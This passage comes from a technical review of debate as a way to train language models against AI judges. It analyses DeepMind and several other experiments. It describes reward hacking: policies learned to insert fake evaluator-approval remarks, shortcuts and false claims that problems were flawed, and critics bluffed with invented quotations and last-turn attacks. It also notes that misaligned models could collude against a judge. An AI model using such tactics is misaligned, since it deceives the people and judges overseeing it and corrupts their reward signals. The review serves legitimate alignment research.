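Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, based on a lead of three standard errors of about 0.7 points each. They warn that this probability is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. If the true standard error were twice as large, the probability would be about 93%. The 45% is even less certain, since it could be anywhere from 15% to 75% if debate's lead shifted by up to two of the published standard errors in either direction.

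The way the researchers picked the peak may also favor debate slightly. For each run, they found the short stretch of training with the best validation score and reported the accuracy in that stretch. A curve that stays near its top for a long time has more stretches that could score best by chance than a curve that rises and falls.

In the baseline, accuracy soon peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop the baseline. In practice, the relevant comparison is therefore between the final policies, where debate's lead was larger.

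### The judge's correlation with the truth

The researchers measured the surviving signal with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth, recalculated throughout training on the current policy's solutions. It can be written as

$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, $p$ the share of all answers that are right and $q$ the share of all answers that it accepts. The MCC is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

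Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.53. Later, the policy has become more persuasive but no better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.92, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

In this example, the difference in average reward between right and wrong solutions falls by two thirds, from 0.50 to 0.17, while the MCC falls by less than half. Which figure matters more for learning depends on whether the training algorithm rescales the rewards, but Google DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary.

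The MCC can also overstate the useful signal. A judge that accepted every solution to an easy problem and rejected every solution to a hard one would have a high MCC. But the policy would learn nothing from that judge if it learns by comparing several solutions to the same problem, as the batches suggest. Kenton and colleagues report only the correlation across all problems.

The MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The baseline policy learned to use confident language, unjustified shortcuts and claims that the problem was flawed. It also learned to add remarks that sounded as if an evaluator had already approved the solution. About 90% of solutions contained these remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's weights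 were frozen, so this change must have come from the solutions it was given.

Late in the baseline run, the judge accepted a wrong solution to the following problem. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile over the course of a day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning, though a critic could have pointed out the false assumption in one sentence.

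With a critic, the policy still relied on shortcuts and sometimes called problems flawed, but the more blatant tactics did not appear. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, which won it a few votes but seldom a majority. In one transcript, the proposer correctly found the two values of $x$ that make three logarithms a geometric sequence. The critic objected to how the proposer had handled a special case, but the judge worked through the case, found nothing wrong and accepted the solution.

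Further runs suggest that persuasion is easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the training problems, verifiable reward led to much better performance on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller with the judge's reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A policy could therefore learn from a few problems how to fool the judge on all of them.

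### A weaker judge and an extra round

To see whether debate matters more when the judge can't solve the problems itself, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. They also tried a longer debate in which the proposer rebuts the critique. Both the MCC and validation accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and a single critique.

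The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge in preliminary runs. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals barely changed a judge's labels on fixed answers, but they declined to conclude that rebuttals are useless in training. Their caution looks justified, at least for very weak judges.

The critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge, sometimes by inventing quotations from the solution, and it easily swayed the judge. When the proposer was allowed a rebuttal, it responded with accusations and emphatic formatting, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the proposer's original solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this behavior because only the proposer's first answer is kept after training. But they describe the critic's tactics as an apparent case of judge hacking and one of the main problems to fix.

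### Prompts to mislead

In another test, the proposer's prompt called for a convincing wrong final answer. At first the policy complied, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as under the normal prompt, both with and without a critic, probably because solving a problem correctly wins votes more easily than defending a wrong answer. The policy's accuracy again peaked higher with a critic than without one, and the judge remained more reliable.

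The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer's peak accuracy was still about the same as with an ordinary critic. This is reassuring about the policy but leaves it unclear why debate works, since a critic is supposed to help by improving the judge's verdicts.

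Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prompt is a much milder test than a policy that training has already made deceptive. In their post about the experiments, they also point out that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Their method assumes a policy that starts out honest enough not to collude.

### Methods that did not work

Two changes to the baseline that might have helped the judge without a critic made the results worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The policy exploited this judge faster than the ordinary one, even though seeing a correct solution might have made a wrong one less persuasive. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster than in the baseline, perhaps because the format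 interfered with the reasoning.

Preliminary debate runs that allowed draws, or that used a critic with fixed weights, also failed to beat the baseline and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer, though results from other training experiments contradict this.

Debate also failed without a word limit, because the critic learned to fool the judge, as the proposer had done without an opponent. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost every problem and drove the policy's accuracy down. It has an advantage because it can adapt its critique to a finished solution, whereas the proposer has to prepare for any possible critique. The researchers expect critics to hack the judge by default in debate training with current models. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked about equally well, but they may also prevent the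 critic from explaining a subtle error.

### Slower training as a rival explanation

Debate needed a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. If progress is proportional to both, the proposer trained at an eighth of the baseline's speed. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a policy trains against an imperfect reward, the reward usually keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. A policy that trains more slowly would be at an earlier stage of this process.

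At an eighth of the speed, a complete debate run would correspond to the first 12.5% of a baseline run of the same length. The baseline's fake approvals reached 90% of solutions only at the 30% mark, so their absence from debate might only mean that the policy hadn't trained far enough to produce them. The ranking with the weakened judge also fits this explanation, because the judge held up longer when the first solution was trained more slowly. The whole batch trains the first solution in the baseline, compared with half when there is a critique and a third when there is also a rebuttal.

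The appendices contain no baseline run at the lower learning rate, nor one with half the batch, so no direct control rules this explanation out. Some indirect evidence counts against it:

- Debate accuracy leveled off 40% of the way through and stayed level to the end. If debate only stretched out the baseline's curve, the policy would by then have trained for two and a half times as long as it took to peak, and accuracy should have been falling.
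- The researchers also matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer's win rate improved until about the 40% mark and then stopped improving consistently, which suggests that it had settled rather than that it was still slowly learning to win.
- Debate without a word limit also trained two roles, presumably with similar settings, and accuracy collapsed. Debate with draws did no better than the baseline. So slow training is probably not enough to protect a policy.

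The higher peak is weaker evidence because, although stretching a training curve over more steps doesn't raise its peak, a lower learning rate can improve the final result by itself. Slower training probably explains part of the delay in reward hacking, but it doesn't explain the long plateau well.

The missing control is to train the baseline with a quarter of the learning rate and half the batch size until accuracy falls, which would take little compute compared with the rest of the experiment. Plotting the MCC against the policy's distance from its starting point, instead of against training steps, would also help. Such checks have overturned results in this field before. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) retested one setting of an earlier study and attributed all of the reward hacking there to two problems with the set-up.

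### The same compute without a critic

No run gave a single judge the compute that the critic used. The judge voted eight times in both the baseline and debate, but debate also used a critic that could reason privately at unlimited length and became stronger than the judge. The researchers matched the number of judgments when they tested pairwise comparison, but that test only compared two ways of using the same judge.

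Extra votes would probably not have helped the baseline, because they don't remove bias. A better baseline would be a judge that must look for the most likely error before it votes. The baseline judge's evaluations shrank by five sixths during training, so even requiring a minimum length might have helped. The debate judge's prompt, unlike the baseline's, also included instructions to consider both sides carefully and assess the critique critically, which alone might have made the judge more careful.

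Another alternative is to have a copy of the policy judge the solutions directly. The researchers came close to testing this when they kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic on known answers. They rewarded the critic for labeling solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The policy therefore had, or could readily learn, information that a better judge could use. RLAIF has no answer key for training such a judge, but a copy of the policy without that training might still have judged better than Flash Lite.

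Kenton and colleagues would expect even that judge to fail eventually. They hypothesize that strong optimization finds and exploits the flaws of any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. If so, a stronger judge delays reward hacking, while a critic that keeps learning might prevent it. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't test it, because every judge they used was weak.

### Why copies could help each other

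Young's theorem implies that debate between copies of a model has no advantage over RLAIF. Young adds that RLAIF is then equivalent to one round of a model debating itself, and that stopping after that round loses nothing.

The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a judge that scores every answer correctly. Let $R(y)$ be the average vote for solution $y$ without a critique, and $R(y,z)$ the average vote after critique $z$. The baseline trains the policy towards the solution with the highest $R(y)$. In debate, the critic looks for the most damaging critique, so the proposer does best by aiming for

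$$\max_y \min_z R(y,z)$$

Suppose the policy can write either of two solutions to a problem:

| Solution | Vote without a critique | Vote after the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The baseline's reward is 0.15 higher for the wrong solution than for the correct one, while debate's reward is 0.40 higher for the correct one. If the judge were perfect, no critique would change its vote, so $R(y,z)$ would equal $R(y)$ for every $z$. Both methods would then favor the same solution, and debate's advantage would be zero, as in the theorem.

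This may also be why the word limit matters. Debate helps only if the most damaging critique lowers the vote for wrong solutions more than for right ones. If a long enough critique could bring both votes in the table down to 0.20, the proposer would get no extra reward for being right.

A frozen critic always gives the same kind of critique of a given solution, so together with the frozen judge it amounts to another fixed reward. The policy can learn to produce wrong solutions that this critic misses. A critic that trains alongside the policy can learn to catch them, and since the two share weights, it can also use any mathematics the policy learns. This is probably the main reason copies can help during training, although it doesn't guarantee that the critic will keep up with the policy.

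The formula assumes that both players already know how the judge will react. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study players that must learn this from the judge's verdicts without ever seeing the right answers. They prove that for some problems, opposed players never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating players learn to after a limited number of mistakes.

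They also show that a few errors by the judge can lead to many more mistakes by the learner. For any number $d$ above 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a flawless judge, but at least on the order of $dk$ mistakes if the judge errs $k$ times. With $d=10$, 50 errors by the judge would lead to at least on the order of 500 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of mistakes can stay close to $k$ when $k$ is large. These are worst cases, and the policy in the DeepMind experiment improved even though its judge was often wrong. But they rule out a general guarantee that a policy trained through debate will make mistakes only about as often as its judge.

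The judge also limits how much of the critic's knowledge reaches the policy. In a second test with known answers, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic only when it persuaded the frozen judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it. Training progressed slowly, although the critic had learned to recognize correct solutions when rewarded for that alone. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have rarely changed its verdict in response to the critic. Carro and colleagues found that judges benefit more from a debate when they start out less confident, which fits the second explanation. A judge that rarely changed its verdict could be one reason debate accuracy leveled off well below that of the verifiable-reward run.

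## Other training experiments and simulations of training

Before the DeepMind experiments, work on debate training mostly measured whether it improved the judge's verdicts rather than the policy's own answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. They assigned two copies of the model opposite answers to defend and used the judge's confidence as the reward. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

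The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, and the judge had no other way to learn what the story contained. Replies to the opponent seem to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading the cases of two consultants who had never seen each other's speeches. In RLAIF the judge can usually read everything, so most of this gain would not carry over.

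Across training checkpoints, debaters' performance with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their performance with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The correlation was 0.51 for consultants, who argued without an opponent. Tricks that exploit one judge's quirks should fail with another, so having an opponent appears to have discouraged them.

### Better answers from a worse judge

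In a smaller experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, another team trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The team compared four training setups: a judge that read only the solution, a debate with one critique, a longer debate in which the proposer replied and the critic had the last word, and verifiable reward.

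The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in all four cases. It rose least with the judge alone, more with the two debates, and most with verifiable reward, the same order as in the DeepMind runs. When the team used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the four curves were no longer clearly separated. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to correct.

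With both judges, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debate it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

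The policy could keep improving while its judge got worse because its training depended only on differences in reward. The team ran eight debates on each problem and trained the proposer on how each reward compared with the average of the eight. Suppose that 90% of solutions are right. Without a critic, a judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so it is correct 87.5% of the time. With a harsh critic, it accepts 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so it is correct only 36.5% of the time. Yet the gap in average reward between right and wrong solutions grows from 0.15 to 0.25, which can give the policy a stronger training signal. Once the judge rejects everything, however, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing.

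Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer after training, and by that standard the MATH run succeeded despite its critic. In their own runs without a word limit, however, a dominant critic drove accuracy down. The MATH critic could write up to 768 tokens, several times the longest critique they allowed. The MATH run may have been too short for a collapse, or the proposer may have had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen had nearly mastered the dataset before training, and they think this is why the other team limited Qwen's reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, part of the improvement may have come from Qwen learning to do mathematics it already knew in fewer tokens.

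The comparison also used only one random seed, and the team had worked more on the debate prompts than on the judge-only prompts. The ranking of the four methods therefore only weakly supports the DeepMind result. The warning about critics is better supported, because the same behavior appeared with both judges and in DeepMind's preliminary runs.

### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which player's learning made the difference. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, instead used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the one the judge rates highest is kept. Like training, this pushes the output towards whatever the judge rewards, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

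For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged each solution together with each critique. It had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the researchers took the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. They then worked backwards:

1. For each solution, the critic draws $m$ of the 50 critiques at random and keeps the one with the lowest score. The solution's value is its average score under this procedure.
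2. The proposer draws $n$ of the 50 solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.
3. The result is the probability that the solution it keeps is actually correct.

Nobody has to carry out the draws, because the probabilities follow from the ranking. If a solution is number $r$ from the bottom among $N$, best-of-$n$ selects it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

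With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% to 18%, and one of the top ten is selected 89% of the time. Raising $n$ optimizes the proposer more strongly, and raising $m$ does the same for the critic. At $m=1$ the critic is unoptimized, so a solution's value is its average score over all 50 critiques.

The researchers applied this to 28 questions, which were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F that the model had to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

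Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the programming problems, which is reward hacking without any training, but it raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding an unoptimized critic generally improved accuracy, and it counteracted the hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Optimizing the critic by keeping the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no additional difference in any of the three domains. A rebuttal by the proposer helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. The general pattern was similar on 30 questions that the researchers picked at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time.

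### The control for extra tokens

A debate contains more text than a single solution, so the researchers also ran the proposer without a critic but with a thinking budget as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still gave higher accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but the extra thinking worked better on Lean. Writing a formal proof probably depends more on long, uninterrupted work, which a critic cannot supply.

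This is more than most debate experiments attempt, and it counts against the view that a critic helps only by adding tokens. It still falls short of an equal-compute comparison, because the control matches the length of one debate, while the value of each solution in the debate condition is an average over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the results found that this averaging accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques, and that picking the harshest critiques added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. So the critic's advantage came partly from repeated sampling, which a single judge could also use.

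The extra tokens also went to the model that wrote the solution, whereas the question in RLAIF is how best to judge it. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers let the Qwen judge reason before giving a verdict and sampled it eight times. This raised its accuracy without a critic, but debate was still more accurate. They did not try Sonnet as the judge, although Sonnet wrote the critiques. Elasky and colleagues' critics gave verdicts about as accurate as those of the judges who read them, so debate would need to beat Sonnet's own average verdict.

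Optimizing the critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the best critiques contained a numerical counterexample. One problem asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$. The proposer had guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$ after checking it against a single sample. In one critique, the critic tried $N=2$ and $M=1$, where the formula gives 6, but miscalculated the true value as 6 too. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tried the same case, got 4, and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

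The true value is 5. The walk starts in the middle of three points, takes one step to reach one end, and needs four more on average to reach the other. The formula was wrong, but so was the critique that persuaded the judge to reject it. The judge answered in one word, so it had no space to work through the critique and find the error. Selecting critiques for their effect on the judge favors those that sound decisive, and in this case the selected critique happened to lead to the correct verdict.

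### Whether an untrained critic is enough

The Arcadia researchers conclude that a prompted critic is sufficient on most of their questions, whereas Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. The Arcadia researchers say their method could miss a small benefit from optimizing the critic, because heavier selection from a fixed pool gives noisier estimates. Kenton and colleagues report their frozen-critic runs in one sentence, without numbers.

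The most likely reason for the conflict is that best-of-$N$ applies much less pressure than training. It can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely. If one solution in a thousand contains a fake approval, best-of-20 can raise that share to at most 2%. In DeepMind's run without a critic, training raised it to about 90%. The Arcadia researchers acknowledge that sampling also treats each question separately, so it cannot develop a trick that works on all of them. A frozen critic would eventually have to deal with such tricks.

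The Arcadia researchers reply that ten samples were already enough to produce reward hacking in some settings. That is true of the judge alone, but with a prompted critic, accuracy mostly kept rising with $n$ or had only begun to fall, so the pressure may have been too weak to exploit the judge and critic together. The researchers themselves suggest that a stronger critic might start to matter once the pressure is strong enough to do that.

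Best-of-N also depends only on how the scores rank the solutions. Suppose that the average critique leaves a right solution with a score of 0.7 and a wrong one with 0.5, while the most damaging critiques leave them with 0.6 and 0.1. The proposer keeps the right solution in both cases, so optimizing the critic appears to make no difference. But in reinforcement learning with noisy votes, the policy would usually learn faster from the 0.5 gap that the most damaging critiques produce than from the average critique's gap of 0.2. Optimizing the critic may therefore help in training even when it shows no benefit in sampling.

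Averaging over 50 critiques could also matter, since the DeepMind runs drew only one critique for each solution, but this seems a weaker explanation. A bad critique adds noise to one reward, and the noise mostly cancels out over thousands of problems, so it would slow training without biasing the policy.

*RLAC* (2025) provides some direct evidence from training, comparing frozen and trained critics under a different kind of judge. A model writes a biography or a program, and the critic predicts one fact or test case that the model will get wrong. An outside check then tests this prediction against Wikipedia for facts or a reference solution for programs. The model earns its reward when the critic fails to find a fault.

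On programming tasks, the policy learned to evade the frozen critic. Over three rounds of training, the share of that critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic trained alongside the policy stayed above 39%. Training with either critic improved the programs only slightly. Accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one, gains of one and three problems.

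The biographies show a larger effect, but a less tidy one:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic, partly because the policy wrote less, whereas the trained critic increased the number of correct facts compared with before training. Most of the errors disappeared with either critic. In a further run, the researchers replaced the outside check with random labels, and the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below its starting point. In these runs, having a reliable check mattered far more than whether the critic kept learning.

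These results fit both sides of the dispute if a frozen critic helps at first and stops helping as the policy adapts to it. They can't settle the dispute for RLAIF, because arguments can't change the outside check's verdict to a wrong one. With a judge that arguments can mislead, a frozen critic might fail sooner, or a trained one might do more damage.

DeepMind's comparison also confounds the critic's tactics with its mathematical ability, because a frozen critic keeps both fixed while the policy improves. Kenton and colleagues do not say how strong their frozen critics were, whereas the Arcadia critic was as capable as the proposer. An experiment could separate the two effects by using the latest version of the policy as the critic but never rewarding it for winning. If that worked as well as full debate training, the critic would only need to keep up with the policy's ability, and developers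 could avoid the bluffing that comes from rewarding the critic for winning.

Players can also train against a collection of earlier opponents. In small experiments with tic-tac-toe, *my personal research agenda version 1* reports that training was best and most stable when each player faced its strongest past opponent, rather than only the current one or an average of past ones. Storing many versions of a large language model would take a lot of storage, and none of the language-model debates described here used this method.

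### Training an estimator instead of a critic

In prover-estimator debate, the second player must give a probability for each of the proposer's subclaims, which would make harsh but empty critiques less of a problem. Guan and Hou trained pairs of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate this way on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models judged the last subclaim.

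The estimator's penalty was its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the ruling. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the ruling. In a transcript that Guan and Hou publish, the 3-billion-parameter estimator stayed close to 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage. Its scores fluctuated throughout training without steady improvement. The proposer's average reward stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

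Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and they say that small scale is not the whole explanation. Their evidence doesn't really support so strong a conclusion, because the proposer barely learned in the main run, which therefore can't show how the incentives would change its behavior. The proposer's weights changed only once every five iterations, about 20 times in all, and its behavior stayed close to the original model's. Guan and Hou concede that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same.

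The failure could have more ordinary causes, and Guan and Hou list several, including small models, shallow debates and noisy final rulings. The shallow debates also left out the long, tangled arguments the protocol was designed for. The experiment shows that an estimator, unlike an ordinary critic, must be able to give sensible probabilities for loosely worded claims for the proposer's bets to be meaningful. Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator on labeled subclaims, but those labels may not exist in RLAIF.

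### Frozen and retrained judges in an image game

In all of these debates, the judge stayed the same while the players adapted. A recent experiment with images tested how much the results depend on keeping the judge fixed. It extends a demonstration by Irving and colleagues in which a judge must identify a picture from a few of its pixels. Here the judge sees only 4 of the picture's 36 cells. An agent that sees the whole picture says what it shows, such as the digit 7, and tries to reveal cells that support that answer. In consultancy, the agent chooses all four cells, while in debate an opponent chooses two of them to lower the judge's confidence in the answer.

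A computer searched for the players' best moves, with no learning involved. The researchers controlled the players' strength with quantilizers, which pick at random from the best $k$ options instead of always taking the top one. With a large $k$, a player chooses cells at random, and with $k=1$ it exploits every weakness of the judge that it can find.

Consultants' accuracy against a frozen judge trained on random cells fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between the weakest and strongest settings across the six image sets. When the consultants had an opponent, accuracy at the strongest setting was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level. DeepMind found a similar pattern.

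Choosing the cells at random, however, needs no opponent and no clever selection, and debate at its best beat it by at most 2.9 points. With random cells, the agent in effect gives the answer that the judge rates most likely on average over all possible sets of four cells. The opponent in debate mostly stopped the agent from finding misleading evidence, and did little to bring out better evidence than chance would have provided.

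The researchers then retrained the judge on the cells that the players chose, together with the true labels, so that it learned how far to trust them. They also gave every method the same number of trial judgments per image, and debate's advantage disappeared. On handwritten digits, the agent named the right digit 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 94.1% in the best form of debate, when the judge could see the agent's answer. *my personal research agenda version 1* describes a similar game with digits in which debate reached about 95% of the accuracy possible with the full picture and consultancy about 90%. The size of any advantage evidently depends on details of the setup.

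If the same holds for language models, a critic protects the policy from learning the judge's errors, and correcting those errors directly would work just as well. RLAIF normally lacks the true labels needed to correct them. But a developer who can label even a few hundred of the policy's latest answers could occasionally retrain the judge on them. The DeepMind experiments didn't test this option.

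The game may also be unusually unfavorable to debate. Four random cells of a digit often suggest the right answer, but four random steps from a 200-step proof would almost never reveal its one mistake. The players could also only uncover cells, and could not explain to the judge how to interpret them. A critic that helps by locating errors would have had no role in this game.

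## Training one model on the results of deliberation

A single model can also recover the signal from deliberation in a weaker sense, by learning to reproduce alone the results a group has already reached. If this works, the group is needed to find the signal but not to use it, and developers can run the deliberation once instead of for every label. The usual evidence, that the trained model outperforms the untrained one, doesn't show that the group was needed, because the model might have improved just as much by training for equally long on labels it had produced alone.

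### Learning from a debate's consensus

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, trained models on the outcomes of their own debates, without known answers. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Three agents answer a question separately. If they agree, the debate ends there.
2. Otherwise, each agent looks for errors in its own reasoning, criticises two others and revises. An agent that changes its answer must add a new step of reasoning.
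3. The debate ends when all the answers match or the rounds run out, in which case the most common answer wins.
4. The model in training writes eight answers to the question. An answer earns most of its reward by matching the debate's answer and a little for format and brevity. Training reinforces the answers that score above the average of the eight.
5. The trained model replaces its earlier version among the debaters.

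Nearly all the improvement came in the first cycle. Six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gained an average of 8.92 percentage points on GSM-Plus and 3.1 points on GSM8K, the set of school word problems that GSM-Plus alters.

The study has no control trained on majority-vote answers, but its appendix reports scores for the untrained models when they voted over three answers. Voting raised their scores on GSM-Plus by 4.6 points, about half the gain from training, and on GSM8K it beat the trained model in five of six cases. The trained model takes less compute to run because it answers only once.

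If a debate and a vote produce the same label for a question, the debate teaches the model nothing that the vote would not. For the four Qwen models, three-agent debate was right 67.1% of the time on GSM-Plus, compared with 64.8% for a three-answer vote. On GSM8K, debate was right 87.5% of the time and the vote 87.1%. The debate also used more computation than generating three answers, so a vote among more answers might have matched it even on GSM-Plus.

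The reward depends only on the debate's final answer, not on the arguments. When the agents agree from the start, that answer is a unanimous vote. Leaving such questions out of training lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on average, and Qwen2.5-3B gained only 1 point from training instead of 8. Some of this loss may be due to the smaller training set. When Srivastava and colleagues instead trained three models to imitate the debates' answers, two became less accurate than before training.

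The 8.92 points are probably an overestimate too. The appendix lists test scores for six combinations of training length and sampling temperature. The published GSM-Plus score is the best of the six for four models and higher than all six for the other two. The average gain across all settings is 4.9 points, though some of those runs were probably too short. The training pool also has 10,552 questions, exactly eight for each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, so it probably includes variants of the problems in the GSM-Plus test. After training on GSM8K's separate training questions, the models gained 5.1 points on GSM-Plus.

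### Learning from a vote

*TTRL* (2025), which trains a model on its own majority vote, is the closest to the missing control. The model writes many answers to an unlabelled question, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The trained model can become more accurate than the vote that supplied its labels, and it comes close to a model trained on the true answers. Srivastava and colleagues' models also beat the debates they learned from, by 2.4 points on GSM-Plus, but a model can evidently outperform what it learned from without any deliberation. To show what the debate added, both methods would have to be run on the same models and questions.

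Training on a vote can also reinforce mistakes. Suppose a model answers a problem with 18 in 40% of attempts and with 24, the right answer, in 35%. A vote over many attempts picks 18, and training on that result makes 18 even more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and uses outside tools to break it. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues distinguish this bias from chance variation in a small sample and point out that the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

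Debate would help here if an argument moved the group from 18 to 24. But discussion can also remove signs of doubt, as it did in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test. A developer without an answer key then has no reason to distrust the unanimous label.

For the same reason, agreement is a poor measure of success. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses the consensus of debates to train models without labels, and reports that self-consistency rose by 27.6% on GSM8K, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer is also perfectly self-consistent. The reported 23.7% gain in accuracy on the MATH dataset is more informative, though how much of it is due to debate depends on how well training on vote labels would have done. *AgentArk* (2026) is further from RLAIF, because it keeps only the reasoning that led to a known correct answer and uses a stronger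 model to extract it from the debates.

### Learning to use other answers

Liu and colleagues proved that an agent's belief drifts towards the truth if its critique favours the right answer, and they designed a training method to produce such critiques. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers pick two, usually one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. They present the first to the model as its own work and the second as another agent's, and the model compares them and writes new solutions. Training applies a verifiable reward to both the original and the new solutions.

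The baseline is ordinary training with the same reward and no comparisons. These are average scores on four sets of competition problems:

| Model and training | One answer | Vote over five | Five agents after one exchange | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
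| Qwen3-4B, self-debate | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-debate | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

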